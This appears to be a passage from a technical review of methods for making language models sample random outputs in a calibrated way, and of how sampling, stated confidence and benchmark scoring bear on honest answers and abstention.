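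The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, multiplied by 1,000, for samples of 100 draws. The first target is a coin with a 30/70 split. The second has nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others with 8% each.

| Model | Coin, plain request | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 4 | 297 | 45 |
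| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 | 138 | 18 |
| Random number generator | 2 | – | 14 | – |

On the coin task, a model that always gives the more likely answer scores 117. With the string method, the long-reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to a real random number generator. GPT-4o also improved greatly, although it had failed when a prompt told it to write a random number between 0 and 1 and use that to choose. The difference is probably because a choice based on that number depends mostly on its first digit or two, whereas summing the string uses every character.

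The method also helps with open-ended requests, where the possible answers can't all be listed. On NoveltyBench, a set of such requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.2 distinct responses out of eight with the string and 4.7 without it. For creative requests, it often wrote a template and used different parts of the string to fill in each element.

Every draw requires extra text and correct arithmetic. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong. Larger models sometimes take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, and any bias in that character then carries over to the answer.

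### Accepting and rejecting proposed draws

Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. For example, one can get 70% heads from a fair coin by keeping every head and keeping each tail with probability 3/7. Out of 140 flips, this keeps about 70 heads and 30 tails.

In general, let P(x) be the target probability of a result and Q(x) its probability in the proposals. The method keeps a proposed x with probability

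P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) for any result. Here M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Heads therefore stay with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7. M is also the average number of proposals needed for each draw kept. With a fair coin, it is never more than 2.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted this procedure to natural-language prompts and called it verbalized rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin and sends the model the result, along with descriptions of the coin and the target distribution. The model replies T to accept the result or F to reject it, and the program repeats this until it has enough accepted results.

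This helps because an error in the model's random choice has a smaller effect on the final result. The model must still accept tails at random with the right probability, and models are bad at such choices. But if it accepts tails 53% of the time instead of 43%, it keeps 53 tails for every 100 heads, so a ten-point error in the decision lowers the share of heads by only five points, from 70% to 65%. The model has to accept every head, which it can do reliably, so only the tails depend on a random choice. For a fair-coin target, it should accept everything and needs no randomness.

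The method does not protect against a model that always rejects tails, which would produce only heads, or one that always accepts them, which would produce heads and tails equally often. The advantage also shrinks for very uneven targets. With a target of 95% heads, about 90% of a small error in the decision carries over to the output.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 targets, from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 draws for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average total variation distance fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.03 with so few draws. The other three models also improved, and in most cases the error fell by more than half.

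Part of the improvement came from the prompt. The researchers removed the random proposals by always proposing the same result and choosing the stated target so that the model should accept it with the desired probability. The average distance was then 0.12. The model's written reasoning often left M out of the calculation, but telling the model to include M raised the distance to 0.18, almost as high as for direct requests. With the same instruction, the full procedure still achieved a distance of 0.07. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the procedure itself, even when the model's individual decisions are poor.

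Rejection sampling helped less on harder targets. It cut Llama's error by 60% for a single trial, but by about a third when Llama had to report the number of successes in five trials, which has six possible values. Each draw also takes up to two requests on average, usually with written reasoning in each.

### Training on mathematical distributions

Prompting methods require extra computation for every draw, whereas training is done once. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given average and spread. They call the method Calibration Fine-Tuning.

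A model writes a number one token at a time, so the researchers had to convert the probabilities of whole numbers into probabilities for each token. Suppose the target gives 1 a probability of 0.1, 12 a probability of 0.2, 15 a probability of 0.3 and 20 a probability of 0.4, and each digit is one token. The possible answers form a small tree:

| Written so far | Possible next token | Target probability |
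|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Nothing | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | End of answer | 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the original probability. For 15, that is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. The "soft" version trains the model to match these probabilities at each step. The "hard" version draws many numbers from the target distribution and trains the model to predict them, as in ordinary supervised training. It gave similar results but took about ten times as many updates, because each number covers only one path through the tree.

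The researchers trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. They measured error as the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to match the target, relative to the target's width. Both versions reduced this error by a median factor of two to four. Some test families were variations on the training families, but others were quite different. One had four peaks, while no training family had more than one peak inside its range. In a test with four rewordings of the request, the trained models did better with their worst wording than the original models did with their best.

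Adjusting the temperature didn't achieve the same result. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, only one of the 12 original models, the smallest, beat both of its trained versions. The trained models also did better than the same models with the random-string prompt. But none of these models had more than 27 billion parameters, and that prompt had worked best with larger models that reason at length.

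Training on numbers also changed answers to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city or animal. In 100 replies per request, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49% with the soft version. The share rose significantly for eight of the 12 models and fell for three. These requests have no agreed target, so the result shows greater variety rather than better calibration. In some models, quality fell as variety increased. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct responses on NoveltyBench after training, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

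The clearest loss was in arithmetic, where GSM8K scores fell substantially on average. On a combined score for five benchmarks, eight of the 12 models did best in their original version, although some of the larger models improved. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work through problems. Most models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training hadn't simply flattened all their probabilities.

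### Training on varied human data

Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen and colleagues) trains a base model in place of the usual post-training. The training data cover more than 90 tasks, including people's opinions, collections of similar texts and random draws. A training sequence usually begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. When it predicts the first output, it has little besides the description, so the best prediction spreads probability over everything the description allows. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, such as a person's previous answers.

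| Measure, averaged over three model families | Base | Usual assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers in 100, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Compared with the base models, the trained models matched the target better in ten of 21 tests, equally well in ten and worse in one. This is a modest improvement in matching frequencies. The larger gain is that the trained models can follow a description without losing their variety. However, on standard tests of ability, they did about as well as the base models and generally worse than the usual assistants. They also often failed to follow precise instructions, such as a request to answer in five words.

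A developer who has data from the target population can train the model on it directly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's chance by the human one. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and one below 1 means too much, which they call over-dispersion.

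The paper shows why training on limited data can leave a model with too little or too much variety. Suppose the target is a fair coin, so two flips match 50% of the time. One model trained on a small sample learns 60% heads and another learns 40%. Their average is correct, but each model's flips match 52% of the time, so each has slightly too little variety. A model has too much variety if it starts with a 50/50 split and the target is 80/20. Its answers then match 50% of the time instead of 68%, until training moves it closer to the target. The paper proves that the gap between the model's matching rate and the target's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model, so a model that learns the target closely must also have about the right variety.

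The researchers fine-tuned four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the assistants had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Training on smaller datasets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. One model started close to it, but its ratio rose as high as 2.2 early in training before falling. On a programming dataset, two models began with too much variety and two with too little, and training moved all four closer to the human level.

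A developer who needs accurate opinions must also compare the shares for each answer, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the answers have the right frequencies. For example, a group that splits 70/30 in favour of a policy has the same matching rate, 58%, as a group that splits 70/30 against it.

### Calling a random number generator

If someone can list the possible answers and their probabilities, an ordinary random number generator can draw from the stated distribution with no systematic error and very little computation. None of the other methods can improve on it for a fair die or a coin weighted 70/30. Baldelli and colleagues accept this, and recommend training for cases where the distribution is only implied and nobody has listed the valid outputs.

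Xiao and colleagues defend using the model itself because some systems give it no access to tools. They also compare their work to studying how models do arithmetic, which remains interesting even though calculators exist. But their method relies on a program to propose each flip and collect the accepted results, and a system that can run such a program can usually draw the final result directly.

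When the possible answers are known but their probabilities aren't, as with a survey question, the model can estimate the probabilities and a random number generator can draw from them. This removes the sampling error but not the error in the estimates. GPT-4o's direct estimates of poll results were well off, and drawing more simulated respondents from them would only reproduce the error more precisely. Developers can reduce this error by using real survey data to correct the estimates or to train the model.

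Open-ended writing is the hardest case because nobody can list every possible story. As with population quotas, a program can still draw the elements that can be listed, such as a character's name from a birth register. The names would then follow the register's frequencies, but the model would still determine how often each plot appears.

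## Matching frequencies versus giving one honest answer

On a factual question, an assistant that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities will be wrong more often than one that always gives the most likely answer. Suppose an assistant's evidence gives answer A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%, and that these probabilities are accurate, so that over many questions with the same probabilities the most likely answer is right 70% of the time. Now suppose a hundred people ask this question.

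If the assistant samples, about 70 of them get A, 20 get B and 10 get C. A reply is right when the sampled answer is also the true one, so its chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

If the assistant always answers A, its chance of being right is 0.70. This is the best it can do, because its chance of being right is an average of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, weighted by how often it gives each answer, and sometimes answering B or C lowers that average.

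Only the sampling assistant matches frequencies. Over 1,000 questions with these odds, the leading answer is true about 700 times, and the sampling assistant gives it about 700 times. But it gives the leading answer on only about 490 of the roughly 700 questions where that answer is true. A calibration test compares the totals, so it can't detect this mismatch.

The two assistants also spread their errors differently across the 100 people.

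| True answer | Probability | Correct replies if the assistant samples | Correct replies if it always gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70 | 100 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 54 | 70 |

Always answering A carries a 30% risk of misinforming everyone. Sampling almost guarantees that somebody gets the correct answer, but it misinforms about 30 people even if A is correct.

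### What one reply reveals

A person who gets the answer "B" with no qualification can't tell that B had only a 20% chance of being right. Someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing at least two different answers, which would show them that the answer is uncertain, but most people ask once.

Two people who each ask once get contradictory answers 46% of the time. Honest speakers can also contradict themselves, by changing their minds or making mistakes. But when the assistant answers B, its own evidence makes B 80% likely to be false, and a better answer is available. A person who did the same would be asserting something they thought was probably untrue. People disagree about whether a language model has the kind of beliefs that lying requires, but the listener is misled either way. Giving B in the right share of 100 conversations doesn't help listeners, because each takes part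 in only one.

Answering "A" without qualification has a milder form of the same fault. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that one should assert something only if one knows it, and an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong hardly counts as known. The paper gives the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a complaint for damages and is confidently told one year. Whether that reply was acceptable depends on who gave it, what it was based on and what was at stake.

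### The case for sampling

The best argument for sampling is that variation between answers carries information about the model's uncertainty. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, measured this with three open models. For each question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token, sampled 20 more at temperature 1, and counted how many of the 20 had the same meaning as the first. In the running example, about 14 of the 20 would say A, give or take two, so the estimated confidence would usually fall between 60% and 80%.

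This agreement score tracked correctness better than the other two kinds of method that needed no extra training, token probabilities and the models' stated confidence. It was still generally too high, and it doesn't detect errors that a model makes every time. If post-training has narrowed a model's output until it outputs A 99% of the time, the score from 20 samples will be close to 100% even when the evidence supports only 70%.

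The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA is a small version of the same idea. On the running question, two samples agree 54% of the time. Overall, the assistant answers correctly 35% of the time, answers incorrectly 19% of the time, and abstains the other 46%, when the samples disagree. Compared with using a single sample, it gives right answers 19 percentage points less often and wrong answers 27 points less often. Always answering A would be right twice as often, so the check is a poor tool for anyone who already knows the odds. It is useful for separating well-supported questions from doubtful ones when the odds are unknown.

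Sampling also helps when the user can recognise a right answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests. Ten sampled attempts at the running question would include the right answer 94% of the time, while answering A ten times would include it 70% of the time. Listing every candidate would be better still, which is possible with three answers but not with all possible programs.

A program can avoid showing each user a different random answer by drawing 20 samples in the background and displaying the most common answer with the share of samples that gave it. This multiplies the text the model has to generate, so Ni and colleagues trained an add-on to predict the agreement score from the question alone. After they adjusted it with 1,000 graded questions, the add-on reached about 98% of the performance they got by training on more than 560,000.

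### The case for one answer

An assistant that always gives A is right as often as its evidence allows. It also treats everyone alike, and if A is wrong, the developer has one error to find and correct. However, people may mistake repetition for confirmation, even though a hundred identical replies contain no more evidence than one.

Stating the confidence along with the answer removes much of this risk. All 100 people can receive the answer "Probably A, at about 70%, though B is possible", which describes the evidence correctly whichever answer is true. It also lets people plan for the less likely answers. Suppose the question is the filing deadline, and the odds are 70% for two years, 20% for one year and 10% for six months. A person who knows these odds can file within six months and meet the deadline in every case, rather than rely on "two years" and possibly miss it.

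Stated confidence has to be roughly right, though, and often it isn't. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94% across models, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. They describe stated confidence as often useful, which may be true for ranking answers, but a user who took these figures literally would have been badly misled.

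An answer may not be worth giving even if its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Precise figures can also sound absurd, as in their example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Here "I don't know" is more natural and more useful.

Abstaining is most justified when a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, or when users are likely to ignore a warning. In the running example, it deprives all 100 people of an answer that had a 70% chance of being right. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

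### Claims and random draws

Sampling is correct when the user asks for a simulated random draw. Suppose an urn holds 70 balls marked A, 20 marked B and 10 marked C, and 100 people each ask the assistant to simulate one draw. No single reply is right or wrong, but an assistant that said A to everyone would have failed at the task. The odds here describe the target distribution, whereas in the factual question they describe the assistant's uncertainty about the one true answer, which is the target.

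Giving the most likely answer can be better than sampling even when the question is about a random outcome rather than a fixed fact. Suppose A, B and C are candidates in next month's election, with chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. The outcome isn't settled yet, but an assistant that names A is right 70% of the time, while one that samples a winner with those probabilities is right only 54% of the time.

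The right response depends on whether the user wants a claim about the world or a sample from a distribution. Someone who asks who will win an election wants a claim, preferably with the odds. A campaign manager wants samples when asking for 1,000 simulated elections to see how often a close result would need a recount.

This distinction removes most of the conflict in principle, because each kind of request has its own proper response. In practice, the same model has to handle both kinds and infer from the wording which one it has received. "What is a good name for a cat?" can be answered in many ways, while "What is the most popular name for a cat?" has a single answer. Training that concentrates a model's output on the best answer to the second kind of question may also narrow its answers to the first. The distinction also doesn't settle how sure an assistant should be before it makes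 a claim.

### Disputed questions and fiction

On a disputed question, the percentages may show how many people hold each view, not how likely each view is to be true. If 70% of historians attribute a war to cause A, the probability that A caused it isn't necessarily 70%, because the historians may have relied on the same source or made the same mistake. A question of values, such as whether voting should be compulsory, may have no correct answer. In that case, we can't compare the accuracy of sampling answers in proportion to their frequencies with that of always giving the most common one.

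When opinion is divided, an assistant that samples its answers would present each person with one side as if it were settled, and one that always gave the majority view would hide the minority view from everyone. Describing the division of opinion avoids both faults, and everyone can receive the same description. But the assistant must get the figures right, and GPT-4o often got them wrong when it estimated poll results. The assistant must also choose whose opinions to count, because a question may divide the public evenly and specialists hardly at all. Where there is strong evidence for one side, reporting opinion alone would leave out that evidence, which is the most useful part of the answer.

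Fiction has a looser standard. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop a model from producing confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, such as in fiction. A story that places a detective in Leeds makes no claim about a real detective, so 100 stories can use 100 towns. The exception covers only the invented parts. A novelist who asks when a real bridge opened wants the correct year, even if it will end up in a novel. A character can still get the year wrong for the plot, provided the assistant doesn't tell the novelist that the wrong year is correct.

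### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Under this rule, the best answer to the running question is simply "A", and mentioning the 30% risk earns no credit.

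Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors may get 5 or 6, so it can also favour guessing.

Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how much this matters. The prompt contained only the question in the first two rows of the table, and also told the models to make their best guess in the last two.

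| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly better, so its lower score came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

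Kalai and colleagues argue that such rankings help hallucination persist, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by their scores. The incentive is easy to demonstrate, but the size of its effect on finished models is harder to establish, and their experiments don't compare models developed under different grading rules.

### The confidence threshold

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that existing benchmarks should state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Some human exams, including India's JEE, use similar scoring, as the American SAT did in earlier years.

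The penalty makes it worthwhile to answer only when confidence exceeds t. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, so p > t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The September 2025 text mistakenly gives 2, but the version in *Nature* has the correct figure. The error would change the decision in the running example. With a penalty of 2, answering A has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the assistant should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain.

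| Target t | Penalty | Always A | Sampling by the odds | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | −0.84 | **0** |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −3.60 | **0** |

Sampling never has the highest expected score. A test can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors, by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p, the probability of being correct, while abstaining always scores t, so answering is still better only when p is greater than t.

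Stating the target matters because no single level of caution suits every use. If a test doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a cautious model does better than a bold one when the penalty is high, and worse when it is low. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust its caution and do well in both cases.

Developers' own rules are less exact. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes as "correct answer > no answer > wrong answer". They call this ranking vague, although three of the four have worked for OpenAI. The ranking does favor answering A over sampling B when A is more likely to be correct. But it is consistent with any confidence target above 0 and below 1, so it doesn't determine whether 70% confidence is enough to answer. It also doesn't list hedged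 answers such as "probably A" separately.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Tests published in 2026 show that telling models how they will be scored can change how often they abstain, but that models seldom apply the threshold correctly. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to SimpleQA questions for four leading models. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1 for errors. In the last column, each model also checked whether two of its answers agreed.

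| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and with one exception the models abstained more at each higher threshold, but still not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

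Wang and colleagues found that stating a penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on whether models answered. The penalties went up to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the ten models still answered nearly every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions to answer or abstain agreed with their own stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use that confidence made a negligible difference. When the researchers applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, every model's score improved, but all ten scores remained below zero because the stated confidence was too high.

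The two studies used different questions and mostly different models. Their wording also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The difference in wording may not explain much, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they tried penalties in a small trial.

However, wording can matter a great deal. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by only 0.8 points with it. A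 benchmark that reported only the jump from 20% to 91% would wrongly suggest that these models follow the threshold.

Moon also tried to remove the need for self-knowledge by telling the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

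Similar problems appear in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and thresholds from 0% to 100%. With a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 other prompts, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Moon notes a different fault in GPT-4o, which abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though guessing randomly among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

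Prompts can still make answers more reliable even when models don't follow them exactly. Zong and colleagues asked models for their confidence, gave them five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and told them the payoff would be 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under these payoffs a model should answer if its confidence is above 70%, so the running example is exactly at the threshold. On a set of questions about lesser-known facts, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%, but the share of questions it answered also fell, from about 97% to 56%. For this model, keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% wrong for the same number of answers, but the full prompt did better than this method on the other two models.

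Letting a program apply the threshold is more dependable, since a program will always answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. The program needs a good estimate of the probability that each answer is right. Moon derived this estimate from the probability the model gave to its answer being true, corrected with graded examples. At a threshold of 50%, this method scored clearly better than asking the models to abstain. But when the graded examples came from one set of trivia questions and the test questions came from another, harder set, it scored worse at a threshold of 75% than answering nothing.

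Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, where they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. On questions like those in its training data, the judge accepted 31% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's confidence accepted 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions from a different source, the judge again did better than the filter but scored lower than a system that always abstained.
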